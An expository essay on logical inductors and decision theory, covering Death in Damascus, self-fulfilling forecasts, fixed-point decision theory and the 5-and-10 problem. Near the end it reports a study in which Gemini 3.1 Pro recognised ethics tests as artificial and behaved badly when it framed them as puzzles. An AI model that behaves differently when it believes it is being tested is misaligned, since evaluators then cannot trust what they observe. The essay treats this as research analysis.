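Suppose the agent goes left on 800 of the first 1,000 days and then on each of the next 9,000. It has now gone left on 98% of days, and it would have to go right for 2,250 days in a row to bring that back to 80%. With a logical inductor, swings like this can continue only if no efficient trader can profit from them, for instance because proofs of the agent's actions arrive too late to show that a run is under way. The clusters of digits of pi behaved the same way.

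For this reason, the acts may not meet the formal definition of a pseudorandom sequence, which requires the share of true sentences to converge over every selection of days a trader could pick out. They are pseudorandom in the looser sense that, although a computation determines each act, no efficient trader can win unlimited money by betting on the acts at the market's prices.

If we look only at days far enough apart that a trader can work out the agent's action on each one before the next arrives, the theorem on prompt feedback applies. The share of these days on which the agent chooses left does converge to 80%.

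### An agent that misreads the price

Rounding the price to make the agent less sensitive to tiny differences does not remove the apparent randomness. An agent that rounds to the nearest cent treats 79.5 cents as 80 cents and goes right, but goes left at any lower price. This moves its threshold to 79.5 cents, so the price tends to that value instead.

Random misreading has a different effect. Suppose that a real source of randomness adds an error to the price the agent reads, and that the error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −w/2 and w/2. If the true price is far below 80 cents, the agent still always goes left, and if it is far above, it always goes right. Across a band of width w centred on 0.8, its probability of going left falls in a straight line from 1 to 0. Inside the band, this probability is

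f(p) = (0.8 + w/2 − p) / w.

A correct forecast has to satisfy f(p) = p. Multiplying by w and collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + w) = 0.8 + w/2, so

p = (0.8 + w/2) / (1 + w).

The fixed point is about 0.773 for a band of width 0.1 and about 0.797 for a width of 0.01, and it approaches 0.8 as the band narrows. For a general threshold p* and band width w, the fixed point is (p* + w/2)/(1 + w), which lies between p* and one half. If the threshold is one half, misreading doesn't move the fixed point.

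A theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues helps show that the market price tends to this fixed point. The theorem covers sentences whose target probabilities change from day to day and may depend on the prices through the kind of formula that traders use. If no efficient selection of days reveals a persistent difference between the targets and the truth, then the price of each day's sentence approaches its target. Here the target is f(p), and because the random errors are independent, the acts meet this condition with probability 1. The difference between p and f(p) therefore tends to zero, and since f has only one fixed point, the price tends to that point.

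Real randomness has to be added to the setup, because the theorem assumes a deductive process that a program can compute, and no program can compute the outcome of a real coin toss. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that one could build a logical inductor that receives one random bit each day, but they do not develop the construction. With such an inductor, the share of left choices would converge to the fixed point with probability 1, which would rule out the long swings that a computed tie-breaker permits.

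The misreading agent doesn't quite reach indifference:

| Width of band | Price of "goes left" | Value of left | Value of right | Average earnings per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77.3 cents | 90.9 cents | 77.3 cents | 87.8 cents |
| 0.01 | 79.7 cents | 81.2 cents | 79.7 cents | 80.9 cents |
| no error | near 80 cents | near 80 cents | near 80 cents | near 80 cents |

With a band of width 0.1, the agent goes right on about 23% of days, although left is worth nearly 14 cents more at the market's price. It still earns more on average than the agent that reads the price perfectly, because its mistakes lower the forecast of "left" and the guard therefore spends less time at the box with the $4.

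### Death in Damascus

Philosophers have studied choices of this kind since the 1970s. In Gibbard and Harper's (1978) *Death in Damascus*, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, but Death's appointment with him was in Aleppo all along, and Death knocks on his door there. Death works from an appointment book, and a person dies if and only if the book names the city he will be in. Suppose the man knows this, and also knows that the book is based on very reliable predictions.

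Let p be the probability the man gives to going to Aleppo, and suppose he thinks the book names Aleppo with the same probability. His chance of surviving is then 1 − p if he goes and p if he stays. These are the payoffs of two boxes that each contain $1, so the threshold is one half. He therefore prefers whichever option he thinks he is less likely to choose.

This calculation follows causal decision theory, which rates an act by what it would bring about and ignores what the act merely indicates. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of an act A as

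U(A) = the sum of P(K) × u(A, K) over all K,

where each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. For the man there are two such hypotheses, that the book names Aleppo and that it names Damascus. The weights P(K) are the same for both acts because the book already exists. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each K given the act instead. If the book is right 99% of the time, the man's chance of surviving is 1% in either city. According to the wiki page *Death in Damascus*, an evidential agent considers itself doomed either way and goes wherever it can spend its last days more comfortably.

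The theories agree for the agent with the two boxes. The guard's only information about the act is the price, which the agent has also read, so the act gives the agent no further evidence of where the guard is.

Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for choices like the man's: an act is ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as the alternatives, supposing one has finally decided on it. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) describes this as bringing a concept of equilibrium into the theory of individual decisions. Jeffrey wanted to handle cases in which the state of the world is not independent of the act, without using causal notions. Neither city passes his test, and neither box does. Once the agent is certain to go left, p is 1 and left is worth nothing, and once it is certain to go right, p is 0 and left is worth $4.

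Even if no act is ratifiable, a state of belief may be stable. In Skyrms's model of deliberation, a person calculates the expected utilities, shifts probability towards the better act, and repeats the process with the new probabilities. Suppose an agent facing the boxes starts at p = 0.5 and changes p each time by one tenth of the difference in value between left and right. That difference is 4(1 − p) − p = 4 − 5p, which is 1.5 at the start, so p rises to 0.65. It then goes to 0.725 and 0.7625, halving its distance from 0.8 at every step. If the agent instead changes p by half the difference, each step overshoots 0.8 by more than the last, and p never settles, even though 0.8 is still a fixed point. The market maker's adjustment map can also fail to reach its fixed point.

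In Skyrms's model, the man in Damascus ends up giving equal probability to both cities. The philosopher Schwarz reports on his blog that Frank Arntzenius endorsed this approach in 2008 and that Arif Ahmed named it "deliberational decision theory" in 2014. Joyce defended a related view in 2012 but, unlike Arntzenius, argued that an agent that has considered all the evidence, including evidence about what it is likely to do, may rationally choose something it knows it will regret.

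Some philosophers hoped that deliberation would make evidential and causal decision theory agree. Jeffrey and Ellery Eells tried to show that it does. According to Harper's *Dynamic Deliberation*, Skyrms began his work on the subject by comparing evidential and causal deliberation, and found features of the evidential kind that undercut their attempts. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) examines a more recent attempt by Simon Huttegger, which combines Eells's approach with Skyrms's model of deliberation.

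The market and Skyrms's model both adjust a forecast until the acts are equally good. In his model, one person adjusts her own probabilities by a rule the theorist supplies, whereas in the market, traders who profit from wrong forecasts drive the adjustment. Their strategies needn't use the agent's utilities, or even represent the sentences as being about choices.

### A predictor with more computing power

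The guard only reads the price, but a stronger guard could compute it to enough decimal places to tell whether it is above or below 80 cents. He would then know what the agent will do and always stand at the right box. One might argue that because the randomness is only apparent, it can't protect an agent from any serious opponent.

This objection is correct about strong predictors. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, a blog post about repeated games, describes what it calls essentially a Death in Damascus scenario. A logical inductor plays matching pennies against a much stronger one. The weaker inductor wins if the two choose different sides, and it gets a small bonus if both choose heads. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, both players choose heads and tails about equally often. But the stronger inductor can compute which side the weaker one will think best.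 The weaker one can't fool it, except on the rare days when it explores by taking an act that doesn't look best. The weaker inductor therefore does better to play heads nearly always and collect the bonus.

The market's forecasts remain accurate in that game. If the bonus is 1% of a win, about 1% of the inductor's plays of tails are exploratory ones that the opponent fails to anticipate, so tails is worth about as much as heads. The inductor also learns that when it plays tails, its opponent almost certainly does too. However, the opponent's behaviour does not depend on the price alone. The formulas 4(1 − p) and p are right only for a guard who has no more information than the market.

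An agent that kept using such formulas against a stronger predictor would lose money. The wiki page *Death in Damascus* describes an objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky raised with Joyce. Suppose the man can also buy a ticket for $1 that pays $11 if he survives. If he gives himself a one-half chance of surviving, he values the ticket at $5.50, so he buys it whichever city he chooses. But if Death predicts him reliably, he almost always dies and loses his dollar. An agent that took its chance of survival directly from a logical inductor wouldn't make this mistake in the long run. Traders would sell "the agent survives" until its price was close to zero, and the agent would then value the ticket at less than $1.

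Philosophers have a similar dispute about what breaks a tie. In *Dicing with death*, Schwarz discusses Ahmed's version of the story, in which the man can pay to toss a coin that Death can't predict. When the man thinks he is equally likely to go to either city, each seems to give him an even chance. The coin would give him the same chance minus its cost, so he doesn't toss it. Something other than deliberation then has to settle where he goes, and to him it will look like chance. Schwarz quotes William Harper's description of such an agent, who "will have reasoned herself into becoming a chance device". Schwarz notes that Ahmed assumes Death can predict this tie-breaker but not the coin.

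For an agent that acts on market prices, the tie-breaker is the small gap between the price and the threshold. A predictor that can run the whole market can compute this gap, so the agent needs a real coin against such a predictor.

### Why four lefts to one right?

At a price of 80 cents both boxes are worth the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer either, and no reason to go left on 80% of days. Going left every day would be just as good, as long as the price didn't change.

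Suppose the agent went left on 90% of days while the price of a share that pays $1 if the agent goes left stayed near 80 cents. Buyers would gain about 10 cents a share on average and would push the price above 80 cents. Going right would then be better, so the agent would go right. The utilities only determine the price at which the agent is indifferent, and the agent goes left on 80% of days because the forecast must be accurate. Each day the agent takes whichever act looks better, however small the margin, without aiming at any proportion, and the traders remove any bias they can detect.

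Schwarz suggests a similar reading of Skyrms, whose model requires the man to give equal probability to both cities at the end of deliberation. The man need not also be in a special state of indecision that some chance mechanism then resolves.

The resulting proportion isn't even a good one for the agent. Suppose it used a real coin to go left with a fixed probability q, and the market learned this, so that the price was also q. On average the agent would earn

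q × 4(1 − q) + (1 − q) × q = 5q(1 − q) dollars a day.

At q = 0.8 this is 80 cents, but at q = 0.5 it is $1.25. The misreading agent earned more than 80 cents because its errors moved q towards one half. An agent that picks the better act each day can't stay at one half, because at a price of 50 cents left is worth $2 and right only 50 cents. It goes left, and the traders bid the price up until left is no longer worth more than right. Taking the best act at each day's price earns the agent 45 cents a day less than tossing a fair coin. The two ways of choosing do equally well only if the boxes contain the same amount, as they do in Death in Damascus.

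### How long it takes

Like the market's other guarantees, this one includes no bound on how long the agent's choices take to look random. If the price of "the agent goes left" were 30 cents for the first million days, the agent would go left every day, and its choices over that period would not look random at all.

How quickly traders correct such an error depends on how soon they learn what the agent did. Suppose a trader repeatedly stakes all its money on "left" at 30 cents. Each successful bet multiplies its money by 10/3. If the deductive process reveals each act the next day, ten bets turn $1 into about $169,000, unless the trader's own purchases raise the price first. But suppose the process doesn't reveal the act on day n until day 2ⁿ. If the trader bets on day 1 and waits for each result before betting again, its next bets are on days 2, 4 and 16. By day 65,536 it has completed four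 bets and has about $123. A much richer trader with a mistaken view of the agent could keep the price wrong throughout this time.

In the box example, the delay doesn't harm the agent. At 30 cents, the guard leaves the left box unwatched 70% of the time, so going left is worth $2.80. If the price were too high instead, say 99 cents, going right would be worth 99 cents. The better box is worth least when the price is 80 cents, where the two boxes are worth the same, so the agent earns more while the market's forecast is wrong than once it is accurate.

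## When several forecasts would each come true

In the game with the guard, a higher forecast of "left" makes left less attractive, so only one forecast can be correct. A self-fulfilling forecast instead makes the event more likely the more people believe it. Several forecasts may then each be correct, and requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one to make.

Suppose three friends plan to meet, and the meeting takes place if at least two of them turn up. Each friend reads the forecast p that it will take place and then independently turns up with probability p. The chance that exactly two come is 3p²(1 − p), and the chance that all three come is p³. Together these give

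f(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

The solutions of f(p) = p are 0, 1/2 and 1. If the forecast is 0, nobody comes, and if it is 1, everybody does. If it is 1/2, each friend comes with probability 1/2, so at least two of them come half the time.

### Attracting and repelling forecasts

Now suppose the forecast is 0.6. The meeting then has a chance of 0.648, so 0.6 was too low. If the forecaster publishes 0.648 instead, the chance rises to about 0.716. Further corrections give 0.803, 0.899, 0.972 and 0.998. If the forecaster starts at 0.4, the same procedure gives 0.352, then 0.284, and keeps falling towards 0.

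A fixed point is attracting if repeated correction brings nearby forecasts closer to it, and repelling if correction moves them farther away. Which it is depends on the slope of f, which here is 6p(1 − p). At one half the slope is 1.5, so each correction makes a small error about 1.5 times as large. At 0 and 1 the slope is zero, so small errors almost vanish. For example, a forecast of 0.99 produces a chance of 0.9997.

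Traders gain an average of 4.8 cents a share by buying at 60 cents or selling at 40 cents, so they push the price up from 60 cents and down from 40 cents. As the price rises from 60 cents, the average gain from buying increases to 9.6 cents a share at about 79 cents, then falls to zero at $1.

A logical inductor need not settle on one of the three forecasts. If the friends' decisions are truly random, the theorem used for the agent that misreads its price applies here, and the difference between p and f(p) tends to zero. The price must therefore end up close to a fixed point, but not necessarily the same one every day. Each day's meeting has its own sentence, so the price could be near $1 on even days and near zero on odd days without giving any trader a profit.

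In the algorithm, the outcome can depend on how the market maker searches for a price. Suppose the only trader knows the curve and orders f(p) − p shares. It orders nothing at zero, 50 cents or $1, so the market maker can accept any of these prices. Whether the friends meet then depends on which of them the market maker tries first.

A stricter measure of accuracy is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the meeting takes place, 0 if not). The expected error is then 0.25 for a forecast of 1/2 and zero for forecasts of 0 and 1. This counts against 1/2, but the forecast that brings the friends together still ties with the one that keeps them at home.

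### Fixed-point decision theory

Abram Demski's post *FixDT* (2023) proposes choosing, among the forecasts that would come true, the one with the best consequences. The name is short for "fixed-point decision theory" and comes from Scott Garrabrant. Demski gives Garrabrant most of the credit for the ideas, followed by Sam Eisenstat. Demski's opening example is the railway platform in the Harry Potter books, which you can reach only if you believe that you can walk through a wall. An agent that starts with ordinary probabilities can't choose this belief, so it can reach the platform only if it happened to start out believing in it.

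Demski therefore starts from something more general. A belief, in this theory, is a function b that takes a probability distribution p and returns another one, b(p), which describes what the agent thinks would happen if it held p. Ordinary probabilities are the special case in which b returns the same distribution whatever p is, because the agent thinks its opinions make no difference. The agent has to settle on a distribution that meets two constraints:

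- the epistemic constraint: b(p) = p, so that p doesn't refute itself;
- the instrumental constraint: among all distributions that meet the first constraint, p has the highest expected utility.

If b is the friends' curve and a meeting is worth $10 to the agent, the three fixed points have expected utilities of $0, $5 and $10, so the agent settles on a probability of 1 that the meeting will happen. If it would rather the friends stayed at home, it settles on a probability of 0.

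Demski requires b to be continuous so that at least one distribution always meets the epistemic constraint. Logical induction places the same requirement on traders' orders. Demski interprets the continuity of b as a limit on how precisely the agent knows itself.

Beliefs of this kind can also be partial. The agent can give two beliefs weights that add up to 1, much as traders have different amounts of wealth, and combine them as

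w₁b₁(p) + w₂b₂(p).

Suppose the first belief contains only the information that a sentence X has probability 1/5, so it adjusts any distribution p just enough to give X that probability. The second contains only the information that X and another sentence Y are both true or both false, so it rules out the cases in which they differ. Whatever the weights, the mixture leaves a distribution that satisfies both conditions unchanged, so it enforces both conditions together, which an ordinary average of two probability distributions can't do.

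*FixDT* also claims that the mixture has no other fixed points, which is not quite right. Suppose the weights are equal, and p gives X a probability of 10% while treating Y as certainly false. The first belief raises the probability of X to 20%, the second lowers it to zero, and the average is 10% again. The claim holds for any p that leaves some doubt about Y. The exception matters mostly because it shows that an agent already certain of something false may be at a fixed point that none of its beliefs supports.

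### Believing truly and believing usefully

The philosopher Hilary Greaves studied cases like these in 2013, though she asked only which beliefs are rational when accuracy is the aim. In one of her cases, Leap, Bob is about to jump over a chasm. Whatever his degree of belief that he will get across, his chance of doing so equals it.

Every degree of belief x is then a fixed point. The expected squared error is x(1 − x), which is zero both when Bob is certain of success and when he is certain of failure, although in the second case he falls. Deliberational decision theory, which goes back to Skyrms, permits any x if Bob cares only about accuracy. Under FixDT, Bob chooses x = 1 because he prefers to live, and he loses no accuracy by doing so.

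A small change to the story makes accuracy and usefulness conflict. Suppose that when Bob's confidence is x, his chance of getting across is only 0.9x. The only solution of 0.9x = x is x = 0, so the epistemic constraint requires Bob to be certain that he will fall. If he jumps with that belief, he does fall. Complete confidence would be slightly too high, but it would get him across nine times out of ten. FixDT leaves out that belief because it ranks only forecasts that would be correct.

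In another of Greaves's cases, a false belief improves the agent's overall accuracy rather than her safety. Emily sees a child playing in front of her, and other children, say ten, are in a nearby summerhouse and can read her mind. If she is certain that the child is there, each of the ten has a one-half chance of coming out. If she is certain that there is no child, they all come out. If she believes what she sees and assigns a probability of one half to each of the others coming out, her expected squared error is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she instead denies that the child is there and is certain that the other ten will come out, her squared error is 1 for that child and zero for the rest.

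Maximising total accuracy therefore favours denying that the child is there, which hardly anyone would call rational. Greaves concluded that a causal version of epistemic decision theory handles most of her cases well, but that no version handles cases like Emily's. FixDT's epistemic constraint, which leads to Bob's death in his case, gives the right result in Emily's. The child is there whatever Emily thinks, so b(p) always gives it probability 1, and a p that denies it can't be a fixed point.

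### Acts as beliefs that come true

So far the agent has only chosen what to believe and would still need a second procedure for choosing what to do. *FixDT* merges the two procedures. Suppose an engineer wires a robot's motor to run if the robot assigns a high probability to the motor running, and to stay off if that probability is low. Both forecasts are then self-fulfilling, so the robot determines whether the motor runs by settling on the forecast with the better outcome.

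On this view, the agent doesn't need a list of available acts, because an act is any part of the world that responds in the right way to the agent's probabilities. Demski's fingers type what he expects them to type, much as troops go where their general expects them to go. Observations also fit this view. They are beliefs that report what is the case and carry so much weight that other beliefs must adjust to them.

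The agent with the two boxes uses a forecast as an input to its decision, whereas a FixDT agent makes its decision by settling on a forecast.

Demski likes this picture but doubts that an agent could learn it. An engineer could build in the belief that the motor does what the robot forecasts, but that would just be the list of acts in another form. The robot should be able to discover which parts of the world respond to it.

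### Learning what one controls

Let f now be the true map from the agent's forecast to the chance of the event. After forecasting p, the agent sees only whether the event happens, not the value of f(p), so learning f is not an ordinary curve-fitting problem. The agent can give more weight to beliefs that pulled the forecast towards the actual outcome and less to those that pulled it the other way.

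Demski shows how this can fail even if one of the agent's beliefs is exactly right. In the example, the agent has two beliefs about the friends, the true one f and a rival g(p) = p/2, which always halves the forecast. With equal weights, the mixture's only fixed point is 0. The agent forecasts 0, nobody comes, and both beliefs turn out to be correct. Neither gains weight over the other, so the forecast stays at 0 and the friends never meet.

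The mixture has a fixed point other than 0 only if f's weight, w, is at least 0.8, so a rival with slightly more than a fifth of the weight is enough to keep the agent from ever reaching the good outcome. With w = 0.9, the mixture also has fixed points near 0.56 and 0.94. An agent that wants the meeting chooses 0.94, and the friends then meet about 99% of the time. The rival loses weight because it pulled the forecast below that frequency, and the agent's choice moves towards 1.

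So an agent can learn about an attracting point once its forecast gets close, because the outcome is then even closer to the point than the forecast was. Demski suggests that an agent may be able to learn the attracting fixed points of f, though not f as a whole. He calls this a sketch of reasons for pessimism, not a proof. He also warns that the attracting points may be terrible and the repelling ones wonderful.

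His example of a terrible one is a television network that reports on bank runs. The reporters are honest, and whenever several forecasts would be accurate, they choose the one with the fewest runs. But reports of trouble make customers withdraw their money, so about 5% more runs occur than the network predicts. A forecast of 100 runs leads to 105, and correcting the forecast to 105 leads to about 110, so each honest correction causes more runs.

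The network's executives tell the reporters to cut their honest figure by 10%. The reporters publish 90 instead of 100, and about 94.5 runs follow, so the numbers begin to fall. This remedy comes from active inference, a neuroscience theory that the brain moves the body by predicting movements, with a bias towards predicting success. Demski objects that the published figures are no longer anyone's probabilities, and that once viewers notice the cut, they can reverse it in their heads and react as if the network had published 100.

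One could instead build the same bias towards the better outcome into the motor. A motor that takes each action with the probability the robot assigns to it makes every forecast a fixed point, neither attracting nor repelling, and gives the robot little to learn from. If the motor first shifts the probability towards the better outcome, only the best act remains a fixed point. But such a motor needs information about which outcome is better. Demski remarks that we might then use the motor to make the whole decision, which would return us to ordinary decision theory.

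### Can an agent find a repelling point?

In the comments under *FixDT*, a reader argued that repelling points are not so hard to find. If forecasts just above some value drift up and forecasts just below it drift down, there must be a fixed point in between. The agent can try its best guess at the point, see which way the results push the forecast, and try again.

Demski replied that no trader can make a reliable profit by holding the market at such a point. Suppose a trader tries to hold the price for the friends' meeting at 50 cents by selling above that price and buying below it. If other orders move the price to 51 cents, the chance of the meeting becomes 51.5%, so the trader sells shares for half a cent less than they are worth. At 49 cents, it buys shares worth 48.5 cents and again loses half a cent on each. But a trader who tries to hold the price at $1 and buys at 99 cents gets shares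 worth 99.97 cents, so it profits.

Even if the trader holds the price at exactly 50 cents, its bets are only fair, so its wealth goes up and down at random. A trader with a limited budget that keeps making fair bets of a fixed size eventually loses everything.

This puzzled the reader, because a belief that wrongly denies the fixed point makes a false prediction there, which should lead the agent to trust it less. Whether it does depends on how the agent rewards its beliefs. Suppose the rival belief puts the chance at 75% when the forecast is 50%. If the agent scores squared errors, the rival's expected error is 0.3125, against 0.25 for the correct belief, so the agent comes to trust the rival less. But in a market, the rival pays 50 cents for shares that are worth 50 cents on average, so on average it loses nothing. The reader's argument therefore works for an agent that scores its beliefs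 for accuracy, while Demski's works for one that rewards them with trading profits, as a logical inductor does.

Kosoy's review of *FixDT* asks what is so bad about keeping to attracting points, and sketches how an agent might learn its own powers with them. The agent watches two switches, A and B, each of which is either up or down at every step. It believes that it controls one of them and that the other behaves like a fair coin, but it gives equal weight to the two ways round. If it forecasts "up" with probability x for the switch it controls, that switch goes up with probability

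½ + ½ × ∛(2x − 1).

This response has attracting points at 0 and 1. At first the agent is unsure which switch it controls, so its most confident permissible forecast for either switch is about 0.68. If it makes that forecast for both and controls A, A goes up about 85% of the time and B only half the time. These results soon favour the hypothesis that it controls A. When that hypothesis has 90% of the weight, the agent can forecast A at about 0.93, and its control becomes nearly complete as the evidence accumulates.

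If we replace the cube root with a cube, 0 and 1 become repelling. As long as the agent has any doubt about which switch it controls, 1/2 is the only fixed point for each switch, so the agent has no choice between fixed points. Kosoy's sketch supports Demski's guess about attracting points. But its agent has only two hypotheses, one of which is true, and neither moves the forecast towards a bad outcome as the rival g did, so the sketch doesn't show that the agent would still learn with such a rival.

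### Drives instead of a search

A FixDT agent has to find all the fixed points of its beliefs before it can pick the best. In *Agents as Webs of Beliefs* (2026), Richard Ngo argues that no realistic mind could survey every consistent state of its beliefs. He adds that comparing these states by utility brings back the 5-and-10 problem, which concerns acts the agent is sure it won't take. He does accept that acts are self-fulfilling beliefs, and thinks this explains why people procrastinate, since to do something they must expect to do it as well as judge it best.

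Ngo first considers the proposal from active inference that a goal is a belief whose probability is held artificially high. Suppose a runner has a 36% chance of winning a race if she trains and a 4% chance if she doesn't, and gives herself a 25% chance of training. Her chance of winning is then 0.25 × 36% + 0.75 × 4% = 12%. If she fixes her belief that she will win at 28% instead, her beliefs are consistent only if she trains with probability 75%. This moves her in the right direction, but she ought to train with certainty. If she fixes the belief at 50%, she has to believe something false about the race to keep her beliefs consistent, because even certain training gives her only a 36% chance of winning.

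Ngo himself suggests that a goal influences a belief without fixing it. A "drive" pushes up her probability of winning, while evidence fixes the 36% and the 4%. Nothing fixes her probability of training, because any value of it would come true. So even a very weak drive can move it to 1 while barely distorting her other beliefs. Ngo credits the idea of vanishingly weak drives to a researcher known as Davidad.

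The runner's forecast is easy to shift because every forecast of her training is a fixed point. The friends' forecast is harder to shift. Suppose it starts at 0, and a drive adds a constant amount d to each correction, so that the new forecast is f(p) + d. A small d raises the forecast slightly, but the friends' reluctance then keeps it from rising further. To push it past the middle, d must exceed the largest gap between p and f(p) along the way, which is about 9.6 percentage points and no longer a small distortion. Ngo lists getting stuck in a poor equilibrium as an open problem, and guesses that an agent might escape by working through a hypothetical without letting its present beliefs interfere.

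### Goals as likely consequences

In MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Ngo also mentored work that tries to define goals without utilities. *An informal definition of goals for embedded agents* proposes that an agent's goals are events that are likely under its model of itself, but only because of what the agent will do.

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026) defines an act as a belief that is more likely to be true if the agent holds it, such as "I grab that glass of water". "I will be hydrated" is a goal, because it is likely and depends on the act. "The sun will rise" is not a goal, because it is likely but doesn't depend on anything the agent does. "I will freeze" is not a goal either, because it depends on the agent's acts but is unlikely.

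The definition of an act is too broad, because an agent's belief that it will be hydrated also tends to come true. An appendix therefore narrows the definition to a smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs through which all the agent's other beliefs affect its body. This set includes the belief that the agent will grab the glass but not the belief that it will be hydrated, since hydration only follows from grabbing the glass.

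That repair doesn't help with goals, however, because the definition still includes everything an agent expects to bring about, even side effects it regrets. When an agent drinks, an empty glass is likely and depends on the act, but nobody drinks in order to empty a glass. Runs on banks are likely and depend on the television network's reports, yet the network is trying to prevent them. The post acknowledges that the definition can also miss goals, since a future Olympic champion may have had the goal of winning a medal long before a medal was likely.

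The definition of an act also excludes the choice between the two boxes, because "I go left" is a self-defeating belief there. Yet the agent does choose a box each day. Defining acts as self-fulfilling beliefs works for an agent whose body follows its forecasts, but an agent that reads its forecasts and then compares utilities needs a different definition.

Large language models seem a more natural fit, since they produce text by predicting it. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* discusses a study in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested Gemini 3.1 Pro's ethical behaviour. Gemini's written reasoning often identified the situation as artificial, but the model still behaved badly in some of these cases. It tended to behave badly when its reasoning described the test as a puzzle or a simulation, and well when its reasoning described the test as a trap. On the self-prediction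 view, Gemini has no fixed preference here and continues the story in the way that fits best.

The pattern is compatible with that view, but the post also includes a simpler explanation, that Gemini thinks the testers expect bad behaviour in a puzzle and so treats it as acceptable. A model with stable preferences could do the same. Distinguishing the two explanations would require changing the model's forecast of its own behaviour without changing its beliefs about the test, which the study did not do. Self-predictive agency also still lacks a full mathematical model, according to the post.

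### Does an agent lose its agency when its beliefs settle?

Another argument from the MATS work is that we may regard ourselves as choosing only because we don't yet know where our own reasoning will lead. But a logical inductor's prices converge, so its uncertainty about its own reasoning should fade. The argument's conclusion is that inductors lose their agency as they approach ideal rationality, which is described there as an unpleasant consequence to accept.

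The conclusion doesn't follow from convergence, because convergence applies to the price of each individual sentence, and the agent faces a new sentence about its action every day. In the game with the guard, the agent therefore stays uncertain about its next choice forever, however good its market becomes.

An agent that always prefers $10 to $5 does lose its uncertainty about which it will take, but only because the decision is easy and always the same. A person who has never been tempted by the $5 has no such uncertainty either. If losing it is a loss of agency, then predicting one's own habits well would cause the same loss.

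The argument also conflicts with the same research's definition of acts as beliefs that come true when held. Under that definition, an agent acts most decisively when it is certain, as Bob does when he clears the chasm because he is sure that he will. Ngo has suggested looking for choice in the fact that reasoners of the kind Christiano and colleagues described in 2013 can have many fixed points. On that account, an agent may be quite certain of what it will do and still have chosen, because another forecast would also have come true.

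## What the market cannot learn about acts never taken

An agent choosing between two acts has to compare the outcomes of both, although it will take only one. The agent with the two boxes could do this because its program contained a formula for each payoff. An agent without such formulas has to rely on the market's probabilities for the outcomes given each act. If it never takes an act, the probabilities given that act can stay wrong forever without any trader losing money.

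### Bets with a condition

Garrabrant and colleagues define the price of φ given ψ as the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, or as 1 if "φ and ψ" has a higher price than ψ. If ψ costs 40 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 10 cents, the price of φ given ψ is 25 cents.

A trader can bet at this price using ordinary shares. It buys one share of "φ and ψ" for 10 cents and sells a quarter of a share of ψ, also for 10 cents, so it spends nothing up front. If both sentences are true, it collects $1 and owes 25 cents, for a gain of 75 cents. If only ψ is true, it loses 25 cents. If ψ is false, neither share pays out, and the trader gains and loses nothing. Together, the two trades amount to a conditional bet in which the trader buys φ for 25 cents and the purchase is cancelled if ψ is false.

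Conditional bets also explain why conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence yields another logical inductor. Let ψ be a sentence that the deductive process can never refute, such as "Peano arithmetic is consistent". The prices given ψ then form a logical inductor for a deductive process that lists ψ along with everything else. If a trader could exploit these conditional prices, a second trader could copy it using conditional bets. The copy would make the same gains in every world where ψ is true and break even in all the others, so it would exploit the original market. (The copy has to divide by the price of ψ, which is safe because the price of such a sentence doesn't tend to zero.)

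This theorem gives no guarantee for an agent that compares its acts. It applies only to a condition that the deductive process never refutes, but the agent considers a new condition every day, "the agent takes the $10 on day n". If the agent takes the $5 instead, the deductive process refutes that day's condition, so the theorem doesn't constrain prices conditional on it.

### The 5-and-10 problem

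In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant considers an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent looks up the expected utility of each bill, given that it takes that bill. It takes the $5 if the $5 has the higher expected utility, and otherwise takes the $10. With some logical inductors, the agent ends up taking the $5 every time instead of learning to take the $10.

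The traders' starting wealth in the algorithm is largely arbitrary, so suppose one trader has $1,000,000 and all the others together have $1,000. Let c be the price of "the agent receives $10", conditional on the agent taking the $10 bill. The other traders know that the bill is worth its face value, so they offer to buy 1,000 × (1 − c) conditional shares. The rich trader bets that the agent would receive nothing and offers to sell 1,000,000 × c conditional shares. These orders balance when c is about 0.001, so the market values taking the $10 bill at about 1 cent. The rich trader bets correctly on what happens if the agent takes the $5 bill, so the market values that act at $5, and the agent chooses it.

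This cancels every bet about the $10 bill. The rich trader loses nothing and can place the same bets again once the deductive process has revealed the act. The other traders were right but gain nothing, so they never become rich enough to move the price.

The market still predicts the agent very well. The price of "the agent takes the $5" tends to $1, and the agent does take the $5 and receives the payoff the market forecast. The only false estimate is the one about taking the $10, and it is never tested because it leads the agent to take the $5 instead.

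Agents that choose by searching for proofs have a similar problem. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. So if an agent never takes the $10, the sentence "if the agent takes the $10, it receives nothing" is true, and the agent may leave the bill because it has proved that sentence. The usual remedy is the "chicken rule", which makes the agent immediately take any act it proves it won't take. A consistent theory then can't prove that the agent won't take a given act.

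A reader of the post asked whether a single rich trader represents the difficulty, and suggested adding traders with enough money to keep the price of every act above some minimum. The reply was that this wouldn't make the rich trader lose money, because a conditional bet loses only if the condition comes true, however likely the market thought it was. The rich trader is something like a worst case, which researchers often have to rely on because the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely.

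### When a short proof is available

Another reply under the post gives an easy solution to this particular example. The proof that an agent taking the $10 bill receives $10 is very short. Suppose the market must price every proved sentence at $1 and respect the rules for "and", "or" and "not" each day. Then "the agent takes the $10" and "the agent takes the $10 and receives $10" must have the same price. As long as that price is above zero, the ratio of the two prices is 1, and the agent takes the $10.

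An ordinary logical inductor only has to make the two prices converge in the long run. If "the agent takes the $10" costs a tenth of a cent and the longer sentence costs a thousandth of that, the prices differ by less than a tenth of a cent, but their ratio is 0.001 when it should be 1. As both prices fall towards zero, their difference can vanish while their ratio remains wrong. *Musings on Exploration*, a post critical of exploration, cites a general result of this kind from another theory of estimation, in which the error of a conditional estimate grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the condition.

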